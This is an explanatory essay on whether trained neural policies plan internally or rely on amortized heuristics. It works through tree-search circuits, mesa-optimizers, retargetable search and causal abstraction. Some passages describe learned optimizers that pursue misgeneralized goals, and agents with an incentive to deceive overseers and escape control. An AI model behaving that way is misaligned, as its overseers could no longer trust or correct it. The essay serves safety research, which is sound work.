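# Distinguishing internal planning from amortized heuristics in trained neural policies

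## What does it mean for a trained network to plan, and why would anyone want to prevent it?

In machine learning, a *policy* is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes. Neural networks compute many of the policies now in use, from chess programs to robot controllers to language-model assistants that operate a computer. Such a network *plans* when it chooses an action by computing, at the time of acting, what would follow from the actions open to it. It can also reach the same action with little computation because training has already built in a good response. A policy that works this way is *amortized*, meaning that it does most of the computation for finding good actions during training and reuses the result afterwards. Real networks may do some of each, and it is hard to tell how much from their behavior alone.

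The difference matters for AI safety because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find unforeseen ones, and it may end up with a goal that nobody chose.

### A courier, a map and a habit

A bicycle courier has a parcel to deliver across town. The *state* is the part of her situation relevant to her choice, such as the junction where she stands and the streets closed by roadworks. Her *actions* are the turns she can take, and her *goal* is the address on the parcel. Her *policy* is whatever determines which turn she takes, given a junction and an address.

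A *transition model* is a representation of how each action changes the state. The courier's street map is one, since it shows that a left turn at the church leads to the bridge. In symbols, the model approximates

$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid A_t=a,\ S_t=s),$$

the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. A *value function* rates states by how well things will go from there on. For the courier it could be a table of the minutes of riding left from each junction. Value differs from *reward*, the immediate payoff of a step: a downhill street is pleasant to ride and may lead away from the address.

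Suppose three couriers are making the same delivery. The first has ridden the route five hundred times and turns left at the church out of habit. The second carries a table of the minutes remaining from each junction and heads for the neighbouring junction with the lowest number. The third traces a few routes on a map and picks the shortest. On an ordinary day, all three turn left. If the city closes the bridge on that route and tells them in the morning, the third courier sets off by another route, while the other two go the usual way until they reach the barrier.

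The courier with the table is an awkward case because somebody had to work out the minutes in it, perhaps with a map. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) describes two kinds of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Decision-time planning* computes one action for the current state. *Background planning* improves stored value estimates for many states, well before the agent meets them. Only decision-time planning is planning in the sense that matters here, because after background planning the agent can look things up. But the courier still looks one turn ahead when she uses her table, unless it lists minutes for turns instead of junctions. So the difference between planning and using stored knowledge is a matter of degree.

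### Networks at training time and at run time

A neural network consists of simple units (neurons) joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its *weight*. A neuron $v$ multiplies the output $o_u$ of every neuron $u$ that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$o_v = \sigma\Big(\sum_u w_{u\to v}\, o_u\Big).$$

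Neurons usually come in layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. A chess position goes in at the first layer, and a score for every legal move comes out at the last. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

During training, a procedure such as gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the network's score on its task. At run time the weights stay fixed. The connections in a *feedforward* network contain no loops, so a pass through twelve layers allows twelve sequential steps of computation, however hard the position.

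A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into the same layers, so it can compute for longer with the same weights. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a small network that plays a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times for each move, which gives nine layers of sequential computation, and carries its state over to the next move. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start of a level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. A policy that only looked up stored reactions would gain little from waiting, though the researchers could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

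### Choosing an architecture means choosing a set of policies

Before training starts, an engineer fixes the *architecture*: which neurons exist, which connections join them, and what $\sigma$ is. Training then finds the weights. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, writes $V$ for the neurons, $E$ for the connections and $h_{V,E,\sigma,w}$ for the function that results from the weights $w$. The architecture then defines the set

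$$H_{V,E,\sigma} = \{\,h_{V,E,\sigma,w} : w \text{ assigns a real number to each connection in } E\,\}.$$

The *hypothesis class* is the set of all policies that the architecture can represent under some setting of its weights. Training can only produce policies in this class, and it may not be able to reach all of them.

A claim about a whole class of networks can rule out a behavior for every choice of weights. For example, a single neuron might take input from two sensors, each 0 or 1, and sound an alarm when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $t$. This neuron can't sound the alarm only when exactly one sensor is on. To sound it for either sensor alone, it needs $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$, and to stay silent when both are off, it needs $t \ge 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$, so the alarm also sounds when both are on. Since no weights work, no amount of data or training can produce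 this behavior, but adding a layer of neurons makes it possible.

Far fewer proofs of this kind are possible for large networks. A theorem in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* states that if a program can compute a predictor over $n$ variables in time $T(n)$, then a neural network of size $O(T(n)^2)$ can compute it too. A network of reasonable size can therefore represent any planning program that finishes in a reasonable time. The theorem does not establish whether training would find those weights.

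### The worry about learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of why this matters. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through settings of the weights. A network trained this way might fit it too, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below") and the training procedure above it the *base optimizer*. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network itself, not a second agent inside it.

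With two optimizers there can be two objectives. Training scores the network on the *base objective*, while the network's own search ranks options by the *mesa-objective*, which no programmer writes down. Training only ensures that the mesa-objective led to good scores on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes to a door, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues fear that an agent's skill will carry over to new surroundings without the intended goal. An agent that blundered about instead would be easier to notice and probably less harmful.

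Their definition of an optimizer depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. If good results were enough, bottle caps would count as optimizers, and so would any well-trained policy.

In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan objected to Hubinger that a behavioural definition looks easier to work with, since gradient descent selects networks almost entirely by their behaviour and nobody can say much about their insides. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a network that searches using an internal objective from one that gets the same results with heuristics, and that the two can behave very differently in situations that training did not cover. To predict which of them training will produce,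 one has to ask which internal structure the training process favours.

That answers Filan on the definition, but the case for preventing planning is still incomplete, because a network of pure heuristics could also have learned to go towards red things. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their real concern is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network guaranteed not to plan could therefore still have a wrong goal. The guarantee would rule out one way that goal becomes dangerous, where the network works out new means to it in a situation it has never met.

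The 2019 paper argued from theory, without a trained example of a mesa-optimizer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) claim to have found one. They analyzed a Sokoban network of the kind described above and found future moves stored in its activations (the numbers its neurons put out), along with parts of a transition model that its training had never supplied. They call the network a mesa-optimizer whose objective departs harmlessly from the training reward, because the reward penalizes every step but the stored values ignore path length. It is debatable whether those values amount to an explicitly represented objective, since the paper describes them as similar to a value function but different from one in several ways. The network is also tiny by current standards, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern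 AI agents internally optimize a goal.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this. An architecture that provably cannot plan would suit such a rule, because the assurance would not depend on tests.

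### What planning is good for

The argument against preventing planning is that it often makes a policy competent in new situations. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without search, but chess has far too many positions for training to cover each one.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of the trade-off. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend bits tuning responses directly, in which case it must divide them among the $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself at run time, in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

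$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$: it pays to build more run-time search until one further bit of it costs training $N$ bits. Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation the best $x$ is 5, against 97.5 bits of direct tuning. With 50 kinds the best $x$ is 25, against 7.5 bits of tuning, and search does most of the work. The authors say themselves that the model makes questionable simplifications. The one that matters most is that situations have nothing in common. Where they overlap, a heuristic learned in one also helps in others, and the advantage of search shrinks.

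A theorem bears on the same point from another direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. On every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. They prove that anyone who can query this agent's policy can recover a transition model from it. Write $p$ for the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and $q$ for the recovered estimate of it. The error is then bounded by

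$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method recovers a world model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which branch it pursues, since its choice shows which is more likely to succeed. For an action that works half the time and an agent that handles 51 sub-goals without avoidable failures, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.14. Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that pursue only the immediate next outcome. Their main result assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but the recovered model is less accurate for randomized agents.

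The theorem concerns information that an outsider can extract from the policy. A network need not use that information when it acts, so the theorem does not show that every general agent plans. A gigantic table listing the right action for every state and every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model in this sense. Yet Hubinger and colleagues give a table that stores a separate output for every input as their example of a model that can never be a mesa-optimizer. Part of the trouble is the term "world model", which, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, has covered so many things that even a bare policy can count as implicitly containing one.

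The lookup table also proves that an architecture without planning exists, but it needs an entry for every situation it will ever face. No memory could hold such a table for chess, or for a city's streets on an arbitrary day. Useful networks are far smaller and have to handle inputs absent from their training data, which is where planning can help. If investigators find no planning in a network, they may have missed it, and even if the network doesn't plan, the same architecture might plan with different weights. A guarantee must therefore cover the whole hypothesis class, meaning every policy the architecture can represent, and that class must still include useful policies. It remains to be asked whether an engineer could choose an architecture that meets both requirements.

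## How do explicit search, learned lookahead, retargetable search and a bag of heuristics differ?

Researchers use "planning" for several mechanisms, so an engineer who wants an architecture without planning has to decide what counts. *Explicit search* is a procedure written by a programmer, such as tree search, that generates candidate sequences of actions, evaluates them and picks one. *Learned lookahead* is computation that a network acquires in training, which represents future moves or states and uses them to choose the present action. *Retargetable search* accepts many different goals as input and returns a plan for each. These three all work out consequences at the time of acting. A *bag of heuristics* instead combines the outputs of many narrow learned rules, each tied to particular patterns in the input, to choose an action.

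The categories overlap because "explicit" and "learned" describe where a mechanism came from, while "retargetable" describes what it takes as input. A phone's route planner is both explicit and retargetable, and learned lookahead may or may not take a goal as input.

### Eight leaves and one choice

In a simple example, an agent follows a path that forks three times, turns left or right at each fork, and ends at one of eight places. The possible routes form a binary tree of depth 3, with the first fork as its *root* and the eight endpoints as its *leaves*. Each leaf has a value of 0 or 1, and the agent sees all eight values before it sets off. Its policy has to choose the first turn. A turn is correct if it leads into a half of the tree that contains a leaf with the highest value, so either turn is correct if both halves contain one.

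One policy is a lookup table with a row for every possible pattern of leaf values. Eight leaves with two possible values each give $2^8 = 256$ rows. At run time the agent finds the matching row and reads off the turn.

Another policy is a serial search. It follows the leftmost branches down to a leaf, backs up, tries the next branch, and stops when it finds a 1. In the worst case it visits all 15 nodes of the tree. It stores no answers, but it needs a transition model to predict where each turn leads.

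A third policy is a circuit of seven gates in three layers. In the first layer, four gates each output the larger value of two neighboring leaves. In the second, two gates do the same with those four results. The last gate compares the best value on the left with the best value on the right and outputs the turn.

For a tree of depth $d$, the table has $2^{2^d}$ rows, the search visits at most $2^{d+1}-1$ nodes, and the circuit has $2^d-1$ gates in $d$ layers.

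| Depth of tree | Rows in the table | Nodes the search visits, at most | Gates in the circuit | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 63 | 31 | 5 |

Two extra levels make the table useless in practice, while the circuit needs only two more layers.

### Does the circuit search?

The circuit's output depends on all eight routes, but the circuit never contains even one complete route. Each gate in the second layer holds only the best value reachable from one fork. If search means going through candidates one by one, this circuit does not search.

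But the search can also be written as a recursive program that sets the value of each fork to the larger of the values of the two nodes below it. On a tree of depth 3, the program makes the same seven comparisons as the circuit, one after another. If the program counts as searching, it is hard to see why the circuit shouldn't just because it makes some of the comparisons simultaneously.

Unlike the circuit, the program reuses one comparison at every fork, so it works on a tree of any depth. The circuit has a separate gate for each fork, and a fourth level would take eight more gates and another layer. In *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to look for internal optimization, NicholasKees and janus (2022) raise this point about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's layers don't share weights, so training would have to learn an evaluation routine separately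 in every place where a search needs it. They expect this to push training away from algorithms that reuse a subroutine many times.

If planning means computing the consequences of possible actions at the time of acting, then the circuit plans. If its wiring came from training, it is learned lookahead. An investigator who looks only for lists of candidate plans would miss this kind of planning.

Training can produce mechanisms much like this. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to output the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a goal leaf, given the root, the goal and the tree's connections in shuffled order. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The network starts at the goal and climbs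 one level per layer, for up to five levels. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. When neither method suffices, it uses a heuristic that favors a next node that is not a leaf.

Starting from the goal avoids choices between branches, because a node can have two children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) states that finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it. So the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied uses future states to choose its next step without comparing routes. This is lookahead, but it resembles generating and evaluating candidates even less than the circuit does.

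*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports experiments in which small transformers had to name the next step towards a goal on graphs where a point can have several connections in and several out. The successful transformers computed, for every point at once, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance they covered could double from layer to layer.

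Whether training produced this mechanism depended on the data. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then trained the same architecture on graphs where shortcuts don't help, and it learned to search almost perfectly. But a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and enlarging the network did not fix that, though the researchers did not rule out that much larger models might behave differently.

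### A cue that nearly always works

In the earlier tree of depth 3, a policy could read only the rightmost leaf, turning right if that leaf is 1 and left otherwise. It fails only when the left half has no 1s, the rightmost leaf is 0, and at least one of the other three leaves on the right is 1. That happens in 7 of the 256 patterns, so the policy is correct on 97% of them. At depth 5 the same rule fails on about 8 patterns in a million, so a tester who drew trees at random would probably conclude that it never fails.

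If the world changes so that exactly one leaf has a 1, the cue fails for 3 of the 8 possible positions of that 1 at depth 3, and for 15 of 32 at depth 5. The serial search and the circuit make no mistakes before or after the change.

More rules can remove the failures. Suppose each leaf has its own rule, which votes for the half containing that leaf if the leaf is 1. A single neuron can add up the votes, and the agent goes to the half with more votes. This bag of eight heuristics is never wrong on the 256 patterns, because a half with more 1s than the other has at least one.

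The voting policy fails when the leaves can take values from 0 to 9 and each rule votes with the value of its leaf. Suppose the left half has 3, 3, 3, 3 and the right half has 9, 0, 0, 0. The votes favor the left by 12 to 9, although the best leaf is on the right. The circuit turns right because its gates pass on the larger number. Both policies had perfect scores on the original trees, but their intermediate numbers mean different things. The circuit's 9 is the value the agent would get by going right and then choosing well, while the 12 is a sum of votes that doesn't match the outcome of any route.

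### When the goal or the world changes

Suppose roadworks can close any of the tree's 14 branches. A lookup table then needs a row for every combination of closures and leaf values, or $2^{22}$ rows (about 4.2 million). The serial search needs only an updated map. The circuit can handle closures if they are among its inputs. It then needs one extra gate per branch to block the value when that branch is closed, for a total of 21 gates in six layers. Without those inputs, it would keep sending the agent towards closed branches, however well it looks ahead.

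Goals can be handled the same way. Suppose each leaf has an address, and eight added units each output 1 when their leaf's address matches the one the agent has to reach. The circuit now has 15 units in four layers. Changing the target address can change the turn, so the circuit is retargetable, at least among its eight addresses.

| | Explicit search | Learned lookahead | Retargetable search | Bag of heuristics |
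|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at run time | Candidate action sequences and their scores | Future moves or states | A plan for whatever goal comes in | Which patterns are present, and the sum of the votes |
| Content of the weights | Often nothing; sometimes a learned evaluation that guides the search | How actions change the world, and how to use that | A general method, with heuristics for the environment | The rules and the strength of their votes |
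| Transition model | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Usually | Not needed |
| Goal as an input | Often | Sometimes | Always | Only as one more pattern |
| New goal | New plan once the scoring changes | New plan if the goal is an input; otherwise the old goal persists | New plan | Old actions, unless training covered the new goal |
| Changed world | New plan once the model changes | New plan if the input shows the change | New plan if the model reflects the change | Good actions only where the old patterns still fit |

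*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists checks for learned lookahead in game-playing agents. They include whether the agent's internal state predicts several steps ahead, whether its plan improves as the network computes for longer, and whether it revises the plan when the route turns out to be infeasible.

A single system can also combine search with stored rules. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write policies for planning problems. Most rules in these policies must work whatever happens, so they need no search. One special rule makes a choice and records where it made it, so the program can return and try another option. The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than the planners the team compared them with. They are explicit because their rules are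 written out, but they search only where the rules leave a choice open.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Policies also differ in when optimization happens. Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, calls optimization *direct* when a system works out a response to each situation as it arises, and *amortized* when the system has learned, from a dataset of situations and good responses, a function that maps a situation directly to a response.

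In simplified notation, let $U(s,a)$ measure how well action $a$ turns out in situation $s$. A direct optimizer solves

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

afresh for each $s$. An amortized one looks for weights $\phi$ that make a network $f_\phi$ imitate good actions across a dataset $D$,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[L(a^*, f_\phi(s))\big],$$

where $L$ penalizes departures from the good action. At run time it simply outputs $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. In the tree example, the direct optimizer searches whatever tree it gets. For the amortized one, somebody solves a million trees in advance and trains a network to reproduce the first turns.

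Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to differ in safety. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can arrive at behavior quite unlike anything it did before. He expects an amortized optimizer to stay closer to its data because it depends on how well its network generalizes. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the best action, while the amortized one would only fit its dataset as well as possible. One reader objected that an agent trained by trial and error produces its own data, so if training runs long enough to come across the extreme solutions a direct optimizer would find, the amortized agent will learn them too.

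Millidge also tentatively suggested that current architectures make it hard for a powerful direct optimizer to form inside a network, because a forward pass has a fixed length and lacks recurrence and the branching that tree search needs. Another reader thought this overconfident. The reader argued that people think direct optimization needs iteration because familiar search algorithms do, and that nobody knows enough about the large space of feedforward networks to rule out direct optimization without it. The seven-gate circuit supports this reply on a small scale, since it compares outcomes without a loop. But it only handles trees as deep as its stack of layers, so it doesn't resolve Millidge's doubt about powerful optimizers.

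An amortized policy can contain lookahead. "Amortized" means that most of the computation was done before run time, but it doesn't specify what the network does at run time. Suppose that training on a million solved trees produces exactly the layered circuit. That circuit is amortized because it is a fixed function fitted to a dataset, but it still works out the consequences of each turn on every new tree.

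*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, says that his "direct optimizer" sounds almost exactly like the mesa-optimizer of Hubinger and colleagues, a trained network that runs its own search. It also says direct and amortized optimization are better treated as two ends of a spectrum, which suits mixed systems such as AlphaGo, a Go program in which learned networks guide a tree search.

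Applied work makes a similar distinction. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on drones, describes learned policies that take over "part of the planning computation" from search during flight. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates language-model agents that rely on external search from those whose own planning improves through training. A policy that takes on planning in either sense could still use lookahead internally.

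### Goal in, plan out

The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. He doesn't specify the method, because he thinks people too readily picture search as producing random plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store usually finds a free hour in her calendar, picks a store near where she will be, and leaves the exact route for later, rather than thinking up whole trips.

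Much of the efficiency comes from splitting problems up. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can go through Sacramento, and getting to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same type. A search that accepts any destination can call itself to solve it. Each fork in the tree is the root of a smaller tree, and the recursive program uses this structure at every level.

Search also needs heuristics to tell it where to look first. Wentworth argues that a general method can generate these, even though they seem specialized, by *relaxing* a problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a useful estimate of the distance left in the real maze. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses such estimates by always extending the partial route with the smallest total of distance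 covered and estimated distance remaining. The straight-line estimate suits mazes and works for any exit, so Wentworth expects many heuristics to depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

He also thinks training favors general-purpose search, because one method that works for many goals takes up less of a network than separate solutions for each goal.

If a network contained such a search, researchers could try to align it by changing the search's goal input. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes that they find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, then find the search process and set its goal to that concept. This would remove the gap between the network's objective and the one its developers intended. They would still have to pick the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method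 robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He also assumes that the network contains a retargetable search and has a usable concept of the target.

Readers of the proposal doubted the second assumption most. One argued that search takes a lot of computation and that training selects for efficiency. A network might pick the best of ten plans, but most of the work would be in generating those ten, so changing the criterion for the final choice would achieve little. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Someone could change the goal of its search to maximizing the number of pawns it ever has, but the rules that speed up the search are designed for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal.

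How easily a search can be retargeted thus depends on its heuristics. Suppose a search of the depth-5 tree can visit only 10 of the 63 nodes. If it always starts on the far right because the prize was usually there in training, it may never reach a prize on the left. Wentworth's straight-line estimate, by contrast, would still work for a new destination. The Stockfish example and the maze support opposite conclusions, and neither is evidence about what large trained networks contain.

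Recursion also makes search harder to retarget, because the same search may run many times for different subgoals. Wentworth replied that researchers should set only the outermost goal and let the system choose subgoals as before. His critic agreed that a system could work this way, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains and to use search only in a minor role.

A different complaint is that the definition lets in too much. Consider fitting a line to data by least squares, which means choosing coefficients $\beta$ that minimize the squared error $\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2$. When the inverse exists, matrix inversion gives the answer at once:

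$$\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The line-fitting formula returns the best solution to any problem of its kind. Yet one commenter on Wentworth's account would call it a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that generate proposals and evaluate them. Wentworth could answer that line-fitting is too narrow a range of problems for the formula to count as search. But the commenter's stricter test would also exclude the network that climbs from the goal to the root, since it doesn't evaluate proposals either. That network turns goals into plans, which is the ability that Wentworth's proposal relies on.

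### Could anyone recognize search inside a network?

NicholasKees and janus doubt that researchers looking for search know what they are looking for. Everyone agrees that A* is search, but people disagree about natural selection and gradient descent. All three narrow a large space of options to a single one. Choosing one of eight options, for example, means halving them three times, which is three bits of optimization. But an image classifier also narrows a huge range of inputs down to one answer, and few people worry that it is planning.

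The candidates may also be hard to recognize. A strong chess player remembers groups of pieces as single units and can look for threats instead of moves, because any good plan has to deal with a serious threat. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a network could likewise search over constraints or compressed concepts and never represent a complete solution. The goal may be hard to recognize too, because any retargetable search must take it as an input, but nobody knows what form it would have in a learned one. A transformer might also contain only "a giant bag of heuristics" and no search.

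Rubi Hudson took up the question in a follow-up essay and was more pessimistic. Search methods start with different sets of options. Random generation begins with a handful, gradient descent with one, and binary search with the entire space, half of which it discards at each step. Hudson tried to write a definition that covers them all and judged the result too broad to be useful. The boundary between search and heuristics is also unclear, since a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down". Because a forward pass has a limited number of steps, a network may have to approximate search with a series of heuristics. Even if researchers did find a search, it might not have a consistent objective for them to identify.

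Hudson therefore suggests looking for the individual steps of search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, merging or eliminating options. This makes the layered circuit easier to classify. It compares values and eliminates the lower ones, but it never generates an option, because the input already contains all eight leaves. An image classifier that picks the highest-scoring label also compares and eliminates, so a ban on those two steps would exclude the classifier as well as the planners.

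## What would it mean to exclude planning from a class of networks?

The claim that an architecture excludes planning applies to its whole hypothesis class and can mean three things. It can mean that no network in the class behaves as a planner would, or that no network in the class runs a planning algorithm, whatever its actions look like from outside. It can also mean that networks within a fixed limit on size or depth fail once planning problems get large enough. One of these claims can be true of an architecture while the others are false.

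### Excluding the behavior

If there are finitely many possible observations, a lookup table can act exactly like a planner without planning. An engineer who wants to exclude the planner's behavior from a hypothesis class therefore has to exclude the table too.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a table of this kind to argue that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence. He imagined a judge who types messages to a machine for an hour. The machine's programmers have listed every exchange that somebody could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random an exchange that begins with A and types its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks from the exchanges that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks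 it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

The machine only searches a list for a matching entry. It never works out what the judge might say next. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner processes don't. Even if that is right about intelligence, the argument doesn't apply to planning, which is defined by what the agent computes when it acts.

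Nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for the hour. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

exchanges, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is refuting a definition, so it is enough that the machine is logically possible. An engineer can't give that answer, since no network small enough to build contains the table. What the argument does establish is that a planner's behavior doesn't require planning. How often the two come apart in real networks depends on how much cheaper rules can shrink the table.

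In small problems they can shrink it a great deal. In the tree with eight leaves worth 0 or 1, a single neuron that added up votes never took a wrong turn. An engineer who excluded the planner's behavior there would also exclude this neuron, and would keep only policies that sometimes turn the wrong way. That gives up too much, because people want policies that act well.

Excluding the behavior can also leave planning in place. Consider a network that searches the whole tree and then, through some quirk of its weights, turns the wrong way on one of the 256 patterns. It doesn't behave like a perfect planner, but it plans every time. The engineer could try to exclude imperfect planners too, along with planners that pursue other goals. But then nothing is left. For any policy $\pi$ at all, define a goal by

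$$U(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that considers each action and picks the one with the highest $U$ acts exactly like $\pi$. So every policy behaves like a planner with some goal, however contrived.

A table of a ruthless planner's actions would do the same harm as the planner on the inputs the table covers. If behavior is what matters for safety, the engineer should try to exclude the harmful actions, whether or not planning produces them. Planning is a special worry in situations that nobody prepared the network for, where a table has no entry.

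### Excluding the algorithm

It seems better, then, to define the exclusion by how a network computes its actions. Block's machine would meet this definition and a tree search would not, even if the two always gave the same replies. Applying the definition requires a way to tell which algorithm a network runs.

Computer scientists have no agreed test for whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Everyone counts quicksort and mergesort as different algorithms, although both sort a list. But whether a modified quicksort is still quicksort is "really a subjective decision", according to *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, considered defining an algorithm as a set of equivalent programs, and argued that no notion of equivalence is suitable. Neither extreme definition is useful for excluding planning. If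 every program is its own algorithm, then a ban on one search program permits a trivially rewritten copy. If all programs that compute the same function share an algorithm, then Block's table counts as a planner because it computes the same function as one.

For neural networks, the most developed proposal is *causal abstraction*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers it as a general account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation. On this account, if a network implements an algorithm, changing one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities inside the network should have the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

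The layered circuit finds the best leaf in each half of the tree and compares the two. Suppose a trained network makes the same choices, and a researcher suspects that a group of its neurons holds the value of the best leaf on the left. On a tree where the best leaf on the left is 3 and the best on the right is 5, the network turns right. The researcher runs it on this tree again, but gives those neurons the activations they had on another tree, where the best leaf on the left was 9. If the network runs the circuit's algorithm, it should now turn left. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if such swaps have the predicted effect for all of the circuit's intermediate quantities, both separately and together.

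Networks seldom keep a quantity in its own group of neurons, so researchers apply a mapping that recombines the activations, make the swap, and map back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, which makes the definition empty. They assume, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.

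The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues mapped an algorithm onto language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm works out who receives the mango in a sentence where "Kristi gave it to" somebody. When the mapping was flexible enough, every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

If mappings are unrestricted, a network that always acts like a planner generally counts as running the planner's algorithm, even if it only adds up votes. Excluding the algorithm is then nearly the same as excluding the behavior. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, so that the definition can again distinguish running the algorithm from matching its behavior. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. Even with this restriction, one network may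 fit several algorithms.

The requirement about the order of steps is more useful to an engineer. If an algorithm needs a chain of three steps, nobody can match it to a network with one layer. For example, the single voting neuron has no neurons between input and output, so it has nowhere to hold the circuit's intermediate quantities, the best values of each half. Its architecture therefore excludes the circuit's algorithm under every setting of its weights, but one setting still solves all 256 patterns.

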